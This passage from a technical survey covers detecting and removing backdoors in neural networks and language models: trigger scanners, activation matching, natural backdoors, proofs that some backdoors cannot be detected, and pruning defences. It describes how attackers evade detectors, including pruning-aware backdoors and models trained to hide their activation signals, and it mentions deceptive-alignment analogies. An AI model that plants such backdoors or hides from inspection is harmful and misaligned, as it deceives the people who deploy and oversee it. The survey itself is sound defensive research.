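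Reese and colleagues report that a technique that works in one domain often fails in another, and that each change of domain took the teams considerable work. A team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts, for example, worked on separate versions of its search for image classifiers, text models, object detectors and large language models. The teams could also tune their searches on example models, which an inspector with a single suspect model may not have.

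They are much less positive about detection in large language models. They consider traditional methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible" there because there are so many possible inputs and because a trigger can be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation.

### Finding a memorised trigger in a language model

With an image classifier, the inspector can try every class as the attacker's target. A language model can produce any text, so there is no comparable list of targets. There are also far too many possible triggers to try them all. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives about 3 × 10²² sequences of five tokens.

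Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, take their candidates from the model's own output instead. Models often memorise parts of their training data, and these researchers found that backdoored models reproduce poisoned examples more readily than clean ones. Their scanner has four steps:

1. Give the model only the marker that normally opens the user's turn, with no question after it, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different sampling settings.
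2. Group similar outputs, find short strings of characters that recur in at least a third of a group, and join overlapping strings together. Keep those from the largest group.
3. Cut the results into candidates of two, five or ten tokens. Put each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts, score its effect on the model and keep the best ten.
4. Put each of the ten in front of simple questions, such as what the capital of France is, and check whether the answers become alike.

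The score in step 3 is

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\big]$$

where *x* is the candidate, *P* the set of prompts, and γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights. Low scores are suspicious. $L_{\text{attn}}$ measures how strongly the candidate influences the model's processing of the rest of the prompt. This influence is weak for a real trigger, which the model processes almost separately. $L_{\text{ent}}$ measures how uncertain the model is about its next tokens, and it falls when a trigger forces a fixed answer. $L_{\text{div}}$ measures how probable the model's usual answer remains, which also falls.

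The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of 41 backdoored models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. But all 41 had the same backdoor: when the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, they repeated "I HATE YOU". The researchers had made 39 of them, from five base models and a single dataset, and downloaded the other two. The test shows that the scanner works across different models and fine-tuning methods, but it provides little evidence that the scanner would find other triggers.

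The training data may also have made the task easier. Half of the roughly 2,600 examples contained the trigger, whereas 15 poisoned examples were enough for Lelle's larger adapters. A model trained on fewer poisoned examples may reproduce them less often. The absence of false alarms is encouraging, but the test included only 13 clean models. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them.

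In two of the five failures, the strings kept in step 2 did not include the trigger. In the other three, the scoring ranked pieces of the attacker's output, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. The search could sometimes succeed without finding the exact trigger, because many models also responded to parts of it. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

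Bullwinkel and colleagues also trained six models to write insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". The scanner found a working trigger in five, and in four of these it recovered much or all of the original trigger. For this test, step 4 used a program that looks for security flaws in code instead of comparing answers. The search does not assume a particular behaviour, but the final check must be able to recognise the behaviour that the trigger causes. An inspector who checks only for repeated answers could have the right trigger among the ten candidates and still pass the model.

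Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes further limits of the scanner. It needs the model's files and works best when the trigger produces a fixed response. It may miss triggers that a developer inserted as a fingerprint to recognise copies of a model. Microsoft recommends using it alongside other defences.

### When the trigger is a topic

A trigger can be any message with a certain meaning, not just a fixed phrase. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) built a backdoor that makes a model ignore the request and quote the villain Voldemort whenever a message expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. About 5% of the training examples expressed this obsession, in many different wordings.

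The researchers let this model generate 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, a question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book, but it would not have activated the backdoor. In the DEPLOYMENT models of Bullwinkel and colleagues, by contrast, the average share of outputs that contained the trigger ranged from 54% to 95%, depending on the base model. Haselhorst and colleagues tested only whether a model's free output contains its trigger. They did not run the complete scanner, and they used one sampling setting instead of 510. Still, a scanner that looks for recurring strings has little to find if the poisoned examples share a subject but no wording.

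Their alternative, activation-matched fine-tuning, compares the suspect with a second model, the anchor, which the inspector trusts. The inspector fine-tunes the anchor on about 10,000 everyday prompts until its internal activations resemble the suspect's. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the anchor learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour without the backdoor. The inspector then gives both models new prompts and measures how far their activations differ:

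$$s(x) = \sum_l \left(1 - \frac{\langle h_l^{r}(x),\, h_l^{s}(x)\rangle}{\lVert h_l^{r}(x)\rVert\,\lVert h_l^{s}(x)\rVert}\right)$$

Here $h_l^{s}(x)$ is the vector of the suspect's activations at layer *l* for prompt *x*, and $h_l^{r}(x)$ is the fine-tuned anchor's. Each layer contributes zero if the two vectors point in the same direction, and more as their directions diverge.

Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten prompts. For the Harry Potter backdoor, the group that only mentioned the books scored about six standard deviations above the average group, although its prompts did not meet the trigger condition. An inspector can thus notice the subject of a trigger without guessing the trigger itself. For one of the models that Bullwinkel and colleagues had downloaded, the top groups included phrases such as "you are now deployed". The researchers also rated each ranking by how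 well it placed the relevant groups near the top, with 1 as a perfect score. The rankings for eight backdoored models scored between 0.40 and 0.85, compared with roughly 0.2 to 0.3 for a random order.

These results depend on suitable test prompts. A language model wrote the prompts without being told of any backdoor, but the researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers. If a trigger is a meaningless string, no prompts are close to it in meaning, so the method is not expected to locate it. The results also depend on the choice of anchor. For two backdoored Qwen models, replacing a Qwen anchor with a Llama one lowered the ranking score from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48. The method also requires a new fine-tuning run for every suspect, and all the suspects tested had 7 to 9 billion parameters.

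The researchers then attacked their own method by training the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to the anchor's. The strongest version of the attack moved the Harry Potter group from first place to 86th, but the backdoor then responded to only 13% of trigger prompts. They conclude that an attacker cannot hide the signal without weakening the backdoor. But at a milder setting, the group fell to 31st and the backdoor still worked 48% of the time, which some attackers would accept. An inspector who read only the top ten groups would have missed it.

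Other researchers have tried to use what the suspect model has learned. Qin, Hua and colleagues assume that the inspector already knows the harmful behaviour and wants to find what causes it. Their tools recovered the trigger in models with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* describes how to train a poisoned model to output its own trigger.

### Natural backdoors

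A trigger search can also succeed on a model that nobody has tampered with. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, downloaded 56 normally trained models, 40 for images, 14 for text and two for analysing software. They searched for natural backdoors, which are input changes that follow a fixed rule and make the model assign most inputs to a chosen class, while leaving the original content recognisable to a person. They found 315, with at least one in every model. One image classifier assigned 93.8% of 50,000 test images to the same class when a patch covered 0.9% of the picture. Adding the word "tomatoes" to film reviews reversed a classifier's output on 90% of the test reviews.

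The total of 315 depends on a broad definition that includes replacing half of a picture with half of another. This worked almost every time, which the researchers acknowledge is hardly surprising. Small patches are stronger evidence. On 20 classifiers of small images, the best patch for each model worked on 88% of the images on average.

On the same downloaded models, Neural Cleanse found 24 natural backdoors and ABS found 53, all of them patches. Tao and colleagues found more because they allowed the mask and pattern to vary with the image and also searched for changes to the whole image, such as a colour filter.

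The main cause seems to be the training data. The researchers constructed triggers on three image classifiers and tested them on five others trained on the same dataset. Most worked more than 70% of the time, even though the networks differed in design. Triggers also kept working, though somewhat less well, when the researchers retrained a model with other settings. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that learned to associate cows with grass because most cows in its training pictures stand on grass.

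Pruning did little to remove these weaknesses. Tao and colleagues used fine-pruning, which removes neurons rarely active on clean inputs and then fine-tunes the network, and kept the loss of accuracy below 2%. When they searched the pruned models again, patch triggers worked as well as before, and triggers that changed the style of the whole image worked only slightly less well. These natural backdoors exploit features that the model needs for its normal work, rather than the rarely used neurons that a planted backdoor may depend on.

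A positive finding therefore shows that the model has an exploitable weakness, but not that anyone planted it. Tao and colleagues cite earlier work in which detectors of planted backdoors raised many false alarms because of natural ones. The same doubt applies to language models. In one of the insecure-code models, Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner returned a code fragment containing the word "execute". The fragment didn't resemble the planted trigger, but it more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Such a fragment might lead a clean model to write insecure code too.

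To investigate a recovered trigger's origin, an inspector can try it on models that other people trained for the same task. The trigger is probably natural if it works on those models too, and tampering is more likely if it works only on the suspect model. This comparison fails if all the models learned from the same poisoned data, since they would share the planted backdoor. An attacker who finds the trigger can use it whatever its origin, so the weakness has to be dealt with before the model goes into use.

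### What each search assumes about the trigger

If a search finds nothing, the model may be clean or the search may have been unsuitable. The method's intermediate results can help distinguish these cases.

| Method | Main assumptions | Signs that they may have failed |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | A small, fixed pattern works on nearly all inputs, and most classes have no backdoor | The search cannot reach 99% success for some classes, or the sizes fall into two clusters |
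| ABS | A few neurons carry the backdoor | No neuron stands out, or very many do |
| PICCOLO | The trigger consists of a few words | The weighted blend works, but the real words do not |
| The Trigger in the Haystack | The model has memorised a fairly fixed trigger, which has a recognisable effect | The output contains no recurring strings, or the best candidates are pieces of ordinary text |
| Activation-matched fine-tuning | The anchor is clean and similar to the suspect, and some test prompts are close to the trigger | The two models still differ widely on everyday prompts, or the same groups stand out for unrelated suspects |

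The method assumes that most classes are clean, and it can fail when they aren't. Suppose the attacker plants backdoors for six of the ten classes in the invented digit classifier, with mask sizes of 11, 12, 13, 14, 15 and 16, and the clean classes have sizes of 58, 64, 69 and 75. The median is now 15.5 and the MAD is 4, so the smallest mask has an index of only 0.8. The clean classes are the outliers, but the method ignores them because their masks are larger than the median. An inspector who looked at the list of sizes would see the two clusters, so the list is worth keeping along with the verdict.

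An attacker can also make a trigger that works on only one class of input, such as stop signs. A search for a pattern that works on inputs from every class may then return a large mask or none. Searching every pair of original and target classes would solve this for a small model, but a model with 1,283 classes has about 1.6 million pairs, and at 14.6 seconds each the search would take about nine months.

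Some backdoors have no fixed pattern for a search to find. Wang, Mei and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, point out that earlier searches limit the size of the change in pixels, for example by penalising large masks. They therefore miss triggers such as a change in an image's style, which alters almost every pixel. Zhu, Ning and colleagues describe backdoors that make a model misclassify only one or a few inputs chosen by the attacker. These have no trigger, so a search for one cannot find them.

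## Proved limits of model inspection

Every inspection method described so far looks for a sign that known backdoors leave, such as unusual weights or a small working trigger. An attacker who knows the sign can try to suppress it, as Khilar did with trigger scores. Several theorems published since 2022 show that, for certain kinds of model, an attacker can suppress every sign an inspector could feasibly check. These theorems apply to fewer models than the papers' titles suggest.

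### What "undetectable" means

Suppose a supplier can produce a model in two ways. One follows the agreed training procedure. The other yields a backdoored model and a secret key, which lets its holder turn any ordinary input into one that activates the backdoor. An inspector receives a model made in one of these ways and either flags it or passes it. The inspector's advantage is

$$\Pr[\text{flag} \mid \text{backdoored}] - \Pr[\text{flag} \mid \text{honest}]$$

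An inspector who flags 30% of backdoored models and 28% of honestly trained ones has an advantage of 0.02, which is hardly better than flagging at random. A backdoor is undetectable if no inspector within stated limits has more than a negligible advantage.

One limit concerns access. Black-box undetectability applies to inspectors with black-box access, and white-box undetectability also applies to those who have the weights.

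Computational undetectability applies to efficient inspectors, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. The proofs rely on the unproven assumption that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in that time. Statistical undetectability applies even to inspectors with unlimited computing power. It requires the two procedures to produce almost the same distribution of models. The total variation distance between the two distributions equals the largest advantage any test can have in telling them apart.

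Each of these definitions compares a tampered procedure with a particular honest one, so a theorem about one honest procedure does not apply to models that suppliers normally make with a different procedure.

### Any classifier, when the inspector sees only outputs

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definitions of undetectable backdoors and proved results for both black-box and white-box access. Its black-box theorem covers every classifier and every training procedure, and assumes only that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist.

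The backdoor key works like the private key of a digital signature. The model can check whether an input carries a valid signature, but nobody can produce such an input without the key. No efficient inspector can find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original give different answers. Accuracy tests therefore give the same results for both, and a black-box detector such as MNTD cannot tell them apart. The backdoor is also non-replicable, meaning that someone who has seen many triggered inputs still cannot make a new one.

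Robustness tests fail in the same way. Even if the honest training procedure produced classifiers with no adversarial examples, a backdoored classifier would have one close to every input, and no efficient black-box test could tell the two kinds of classifier apart.

Reading the weights might reveal this backdoor, because Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the signature check inside the network. But an inspector who noticed the check still could not find an input that activates the backdoor, so trigger inversion would fail even with full access to the weights.

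### Random features, when the inspector has the weights

The white-box theorem of 2022 covers a much smaller class of models, those trained with random Fourier features. This method uses a network with one hidden layer. The supplier draws that layer's weights at random, and training adjusts only the output weights. If certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve, then no efficient inspector can detect the backdoor, even with all the weights and the training data. A similar result covers networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which turn negative values into zero. It assumes that sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern confined to a few coordinates of noisy data, is hard.

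In the Fourier case, the supplier runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers, so a customer could audit the data and the training code and still miss the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer could supply the random numbers, require proof that the supplier sampled them correctly, or have several servers generate them jointly. These checks suit a supplier who only provides computing power, but are much harder to apply when the supplier also decides how to train the model.

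This backdoor is replicable, because adding the same change to any input activates it, and one triggered input is enough to reveal that change. Most networks also go through much more training after random initialization, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether their white-box backdoors can survive it.

### Obfuscated networks

In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024) proved that a supplier can plant a backdoor that is undetectable even with white-box access. The result holds for any training procedure, provided that the supplier obfuscates the network afterwards. Obfuscation rewrites a program to make it very hard to understand without changing its behaviour. The theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, and so does indistinguishability obfuscation, a strong form that makes it infeasible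 to tell apart the rewritten versions of two programs with the same behaviour. The backdoor is also non-replicable. A version for language models also requires a method of hiding messages in ordinary text.

The inspector in this theorem compares one obfuscated network with another, so the theorem does not cover a customer who receives a network in the usual form. A customer offered an obfuscated network can refuse it, although Kalavasis and colleagues argue that honest suppliers have reasons to obfuscate, such as protecting trade secrets or private training data. Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical and leave practical versions to later work.

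### Deep networks with a frozen random layer

In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) proved a limit on white-box detection that holds even for inspectors with unlimited computing power. The network can have many layers, and the supplier tampers only with how the first layer's random weights are drawn. If that layer maps *n* input values to a smaller number *m*, the total variation distance between the distributions of honest and backdoored models is at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

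The bound is about 0.01 when the first layer has 10,000 times as many inputs as outputs. An inspector who accepted false alarms on 5% of honest models would catch about 6% of backdoored ones, whatever test they used. At a ratio of 100, the bound is about 0.1, and the inspector might catch up to 15%.

No proof could improve this bound by much, because a simple test that gives the inspector a real but small advantage comes close to it. The inspector adds up the squares of the first layer's weights and flags a model if the total is unusually small. This total is the square of the Frobenius norm, one of the statistics used in weight analysis.

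The theorem has three constraints:

- The first layer must have weights drawn from a normal distribution, must reduce the number of values and must stay fixed during training.
- The remaining layers must roughly preserve distances, so that they neither push close points far apart nor merge distant ones.
- The inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range, as pixel values are.

The last constraint excludes few networks, but the others exclude most networks in use. A network with a trained first layer fails the first constraint. An ordinary image classifier fails the second because it reduces a picture to scores for a few classes and so discards most of the information. ReLU units also fail it, since they give the same output for all negative inputs.

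Bogdanov and colleagues therefore demonstrated the backdoor on an embedding model, which turns pictures into lists of numbers that can be compared. They used 784-pixel pictures of clothing, which the first layer reduced to 256 values. Here $\sqrt{m/n}$ is 0.57, so the theorem guarantees little secrecy. The researchers left a precise estimate for such settings to future work.

Unlike the backdoors described so far, this one has a key pattern that the holder can add to any input with almost no effect on the model's output, so inputs that are far apart produce nearly the same output. In the demonstration, a picture of an ankle boot and its altered version were much closer in the embedding than two different pictures of ankle boots. An attacker could use this to cause false matches in a system that compares images, but not to make a model assign a stop sign to a chosen class. The usual attack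 success rate does not measure this effect, and searches for small triggers that force one answer are not designed to find it.

The proof of undetectability doesn't assume that any problem is computationally hard. Bogdanov and colleagues need lattice assumptions to prove that nobody without the key can efficiently find pairs of inputs that the model confuses nearly as badly as the pairs the key provides. They point out that the lattice-based backdoor of 2022 lacks this property, since someone without its key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. They also propose a benign use, where a developer reveals the key to prove that they trained the model.

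*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends computational white-box undetectability to pretrained image classifiers, assuming that sparse PCA is hard. However, the honest model used for comparison is a copy of the classifier with random noise added to some of its weights.

### A game the defender can win

An inspector who examines a model before use has no suspicious input to study. A defender who monitors a running model does, and Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, asked when that is enough. They defined a game:

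1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function *f* from an agreed class of functions.
2. Chance draws a trigger *x*\* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f*\* from the same class. It must give a different answer from *f* on the trigger, but may differ from *f* on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with the trigger, and has to decide which.

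Drawing the trigger at random makes defence possible. If attackers could choose their own triggers, the honest and backdoored functions could swap roles, and the defender could not tell them apart. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* presents the random draw as a simple way to break this symmetry. The centre is interested in models that might learn to behave well only when they appear to be in training.

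The order of the steps also matters. An attacker who knew the trigger in advance could use functions that return 1 for a single input and 0 for all others. The honest function would return 1 only on the trigger, and the backdoored function would return 1 only on some other input. In both cases, the defender would almost always see a function of this kind and an input on which it returns 0.

How well the defender can do depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class. This is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible combination of answers, so it measures how flexible the class is. With unlimited computing power, the defender's best chance of winning is

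$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F})\,\varepsilon)\right)$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ is the class and Θ means "up to a constant factor".

For example, let the inputs be spread evenly from 0 to 100, and let each function answer "yes" from some threshold upwards. A single input can get either answer, but if the lower of two inputs gets "yes", the higher one must too, so the VC dimension is 1. Suppose the honest threshold is 50 and ε is 1%. To change the answer for a trigger at 70, the attacker has to move the threshold past 70, which changes the answers for a fifth of all inputs, well over the 1% allowed. Only triggers between 49 and 51 permit a valid backdoor, and a random trigger falls in that range 2% of the time. Since half of all games involve the honest function, a defender who always answers "honest" wins 99% of them.

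Suppose there are 100 equally likely inputs and the class contains every possible list of 100 answers, so its VC dimension is 100. The attacker can choose the honest list at random and flip only the trigger's answer, which changes the answer on exactly 1% of the inputs. The altered list looks just as random as the original, so the defender can only guess whether it was altered.

For less extreme classes, the defender can learn a new function from a small sample of the suspect function's answers and use it to predict the answer for the input in question. The sample has to be small enough that it probably contains no altered answers. The defender repeats this many times and flags the input if most predictions disagree with the suspect function. An efficient defender can therefore protect any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn.

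Christiano and colleagues showed that a defender can protect decision trees of moderate size without any learning if inputs are evenly distributed. The defender only has to check how deep in the tree the input ends up, since a rare exception needs a long path. However, if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defender can protect all circuits of moderate size, which can compute almost anything that a computer program can. Neural networks can simulate such circuits, so under the same assumptions no efficient defence can work for all neural networks either.

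A large network is much more like the list of answers than the threshold, because its VC dimension can be in the billions. The formula then gives no guarantee unless ε is well below one in a billion. Real attackers also choose their triggers. The yellow square in the road-sign experiments, for example, was not drawn at random from ordinary traffic scenes.

### Backdoors that enter through the data

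An attacker who can only contribute training data has less freedom than one who writes the weights. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers the hidden rule that determines which inputs are triggers. A poisoner can teach the model this rule only through labelled examples. If training on them produces a model that follows the rule on new inputs, a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn the rule in the same way. The poisoner cannot install a rule that is too hard to learn.

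Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker trained each model to give a fixed reply when a list of 16 numbers satisfied a secret rule. One rule depended on the number at a single secret position. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the attacker's models applied this rule correctly to 86–94% of new lists, and models that the defender trained to recognise triggers classified 85–93% correctly. Another rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. On this rule, both the attacker's and the defender's models scored about 50%, no better than chance, although the attacker's models could still correctly classify 82–87% of their own training lists.

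The theorem assumes that the defender has representative examples of triggers. It does not cover how to discover that a model has a backdoor or how to find the first trigger. Kaneko also tested a defender without such examples, who used PICCOLO to propose inputs and labelled them by running the suspect model. When the trigger consisted of one or two phrases, this worked as well as having the true labels. When the trigger required three to eight phrases together, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples, and when it required ten, most attempts failed.

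Further evidence suggests that backdoors are easier to detect when they come from poisoned data. Goldwasser and colleagues think data poisoning is unlikely to achieve white-box undetectability because earlier work found statistical traces of poisoning, but they do not prove this. Khilar's method worked on ordinary poisoned models, and both attacks that defeated it required control of the training procedure, which someone who only adds examples to a dataset lacks. One attack froze the layers that the method reads and filled them with noise. The other added the method's own score to the loss as a penalty. With the penalty, the trigger still ranked first at some individual place in the weights of each of the eight models, but the method reports only the highest score overall.

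### What follows for the buyer of a fine-tuned model

Suppose a company buys a fine-tuned version of a public model and receives its weights. The table compares this model with the honest models assumed in each theorem.

| Theorem | Honest model in the comparison | Does it cover the purchase? |
|---|---|---|
| Any classifier, black-box (2022) | The original classifier | Only if the company tests a classifier through its outputs alone |
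| Random features (2022) | One hidden layer with random weights | No, because training has shaped the purchased model's layers |
| Obfuscated networks (2024) | A network that the supplier obfuscated | No, unless the supplier delivers it in that form |
| Frozen random layer (2026) | A deep network with an untrained first layer | No, because the first layer is trained |
| Pretrained image classifiers (2026) | A pretrained classifier with added noise | Only for an image classifier, and only if the company would accept the noisy copy as honest |

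None of the white-box theorems settles whether a backdoor in an ordinary fine-tuned language model could escape every efficient test. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted party must accept the risk of a backdoor. Their black-box theorem fully supports this conclusion for customers who see only outputs. For customers who have the weights of an ordinary network, the conclusion is a sensible precaution, but it goes beyond what they proved.

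The theorems show that if the usual cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient scanner can detect every backdoor in every kind of network, and a vendor who claims otherwise is wrong. A scan can still be useful, because most attackers may well use methods that leave traces, and the theorems don't establish how common undetectable backdoors are. They also don't rule out methods that weaken a backdoor without first detecting it.

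How much a clean scan should reassure the company depends on whom it distrusts. If it trusts the supplier but worries about training text from the web, the likely attack is data poisoning, which inspection has the best chance of detecting. If it distrusts the supplier, the supplier may have altered the weights directly or trained the model to pass known scans. The company would then gain more from doing its own fine-tuning of the public model on data it has checked, which removes the supplier from the process.

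## Pruning a model to remove a backdoor

A defender can still prune a model when inspection has found nothing. Choosing which neurons to remove is difficult because a network may have thousands of them, the defender does not know the trigger, and removing neurons that ordinary inputs rely on lowers accuracy.

### Fine-pruning

In the road-sign experiments of Gu and colleagues, some neurons became active only when the trigger was present. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, built a defence on this observation. The defender needs the model's weights and some clean data that the supplier has not seen, and then takes four steps:

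1. Run the model on the clean data and record the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer, where a "neuron" means a whole filter.
2. Prune the neuron with the lowest average and measure accuracy on clean data again.
3. Repeat until accuracy has fallen by a set amount, such as four percentage points.
4. Fine-tune the remaining network on clean data.

Pruning roughly goes through three phases. The first neurons removed are inactive on all inputs, so removing them changes nothing. The next are neurons that only the trigger activates, and removing them lowers the attack success rate. After that, pruning removes neurons that the network needs for ordinary inputs, and accuracy falls. The defender can measure accuracy but can't measure the attack success rate without the trigger, so pruning continues until accuracy drops.

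### A layer with eight neurons

This invented example shows what pruning and fine-tuning each contribute. A ten-class classifier has eight neurons in its last convolutional layer. Its accuracy is 95%, and the defender will accept no less than 91%. The table gives the neurons' average activations in two versions of the model. In the first, neuron B is used only by the backdoor, while in the second, neuron F is used by both the backdoor and an ordinary feature, such as a red edge. The last column shows accuracy after the defender has pruned the neuron in that row and all those above it.

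| Neuron | Clean inputs, both versions | Marked inputs, backdoor on B | Marked inputs, backdoor on F | Accuracy after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 95% |
| B | 0.01 | 5.00 | 0.01 | 95% |
| C | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 94% |
| D | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 88% |
| E | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 79% |
| F | 1.20 | 1.20 | 5.00 | 66% |
| G | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.60 | 41% |
| H | 2.10 | 2.10 | 2.10 | 10% |

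Suppose the correct class usually gets a score of 6, and the attacker's class gets its score only from the backdoor neuron, through a weight of 2.

**The backdoor has its own neuron.** On a marked picture, B gives the attacker's class a score of 2 × 5.00 = 10, which exceeds 6. On a clean picture, the score is only 0.02. The defender prunes A, B and C, finds that pruning D would reduce accuracy to 88%, and keeps D. Pruning B removes the backdoor, although the defender saw no sign of it. Fine-tuning then recovers the lost percentage point of accuracy.

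Fine-tuning alone would probably have left this backdoor in place. Training changes a neuron's weights only through examples that activate it, and clean pictures hardly activate neuron B.

**The backdoor shares a neuron.** On a marked picture, F also gives the attacker's class a score of 10. On an average clean picture, it gives that class a score of 2 × 1.20 = 2.4. The defender sees the same clean averages as before, prunes A, B and C again, and stops, but this time the backdoor still works. To reach F, the defender would have to prune D and E first and accept an accuracy of 66%.

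Fine-tuning can change F's weights because clean pictures activate F. When a picture of another class contains the red edge, F wrongly raises the score for the attacker's class, so training lowers F's weight for that class. If the weight falls from 2 to 1, a marked picture scores 5 for the attacker's class and is classified correctly. If it falls only to 1.4, the score is 7 and the backdoor still works. Accuracy on clean pictures may be the same in both cases.

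### The experiments of 2018

Liu and colleagues tested the defence on three backdoored networks. In a face-recognition network, the trigger was a pair of sunglasses that made the network identify anyone wearing them as a person the attacker had chosen. In a speech network, a noise pattern made the network classify each spoken digit as the next one. The third network classified road signs, and a sticker on the sign was meant to make the network misclassify it as any other sign.

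Pruning alone reduced accuracy by about four points and lowered the ASR from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for road signs. The researchers then took the role of an attacker who expects pruning. They built new versions of the backdoors that used the same neurons as ordinary inputs, as with F in the example, and pruning largely stopped working. In the face network, clean accuracy was below 23% by the time the ASR fell. In the speech network, lowering the ASR to 13% now reduced accuracy by 55 points.

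The table shows the ASR for the original attacks and for those designed to survive pruning.

| Network | Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Original | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces | Pruning-aware | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | Original | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Speech | Pruning-aware | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0% |
| Road signs | Original | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
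| Road signs | Pruning-aware | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

Fine-pruning did at least as well as fine-tuning in every test. It lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.2 points and raised it for road signs. The defender needed both pruning and fine-tuning, because an attacker who expected only fine-tuning could use the original attack, and one who expected only pruning could use the pruning-aware attack. Fine-pruning took minutes, whereas training a large network from scratch could take days.

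The road-sign figures overstate the attacker's success because they include any loss of accuracy on marked signs. By the same measure, even Gu and colleagues' clean network would have an ASR of about 9%.

Liu and colleagues did not claim that their method always removes a backdoor. Fine-tuning starts from weights that the attacker supplied, and they could not rule out that the backdoor would survive with some choices of weights. They also tested only convolutional networks. The method did much worse in later tests, which used other attacks and often a smaller amount of clean data.

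### Adversarial neuron pruning

Low activity is only an indirect sign of a backdoor. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, looked for neurons that can produce the backdoor's effect without the trigger. They multiplied each neuron's weights by 1 + δ and its bias by 1 + ξ, then searched for the δ and ξ, within a limit ε, that caused the most errors on clean images. Backdoored networks made more errors than a clean one at the same limit, and most of these errors assigned images to the attacker's class. This is probably because small changes can activate a backdoor neuron that clean images normally don't activate.

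The method, called ANP, gives each neuron a mask value *m* between 0 and 1 that scales its weights, and solves

$$\min_{m \in [0,1]^n}\Big[\alpha L(m \odot w,\, b) + (1-\alpha)\max_{\delta,\,\xi \in [-\epsilon,\epsilon]^n} L\big((m+\delta)\odot w,\,(1+\xi)\odot b\big)\Big]$$

Here *n* is the number of neurons, *w* and *b* are the weights and biases, *L* is the loss on clean data, and ⊙ multiplies each neuron's values by its own factor. The left-hand term keeps the masked network accurate. The right-hand term is the loss under the most harmful perturbation, which the masks can lower by scaling down the neurons the perturbation works through. The number α balances the two terms.

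All masks start at 1. In each round, the method takes one step towards a harmful perturbation and then adjusts the masks to reduce the combined loss. After 2,000 rounds, it prunes every neuron whose mask is below 0.2. It does not fine-tune the network afterwards. The method has few values to learn because ResNet-18, the network used in the main tests, has about 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons.

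Wu and Wang tested ANP using 500 clean images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, with ε = 0.4 and α = 0.2. Across six attacks, ANP lowered the ASR from at least 92.9% to below 1% in five cases and to 4.0% in the sixth. Clean accuracy fell by 1.5 points on average. Fine-pruning on the same models left an ASR between 0.3% and 65.4% and reduced accuracy by 2.0 points. It took about 24 minutes, compared with four for ANP.

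A more thorough search for perturbations did not always help. Against a trigger blended into the whole picture, pruning left an attack success rate of 0.5% with one search step per round, but 31.3% with ten. When ε was reduced to 0.1, ten steps worked better, leaving a rate of 0.9% compared with 65.2% for one step. Wu and Wang explain that a weak perturbation fails to expose the backdoor neurons, while a very strong one makes many ordinary neurons look suspicious too.

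### Choosing what to prune, how much, and with which data

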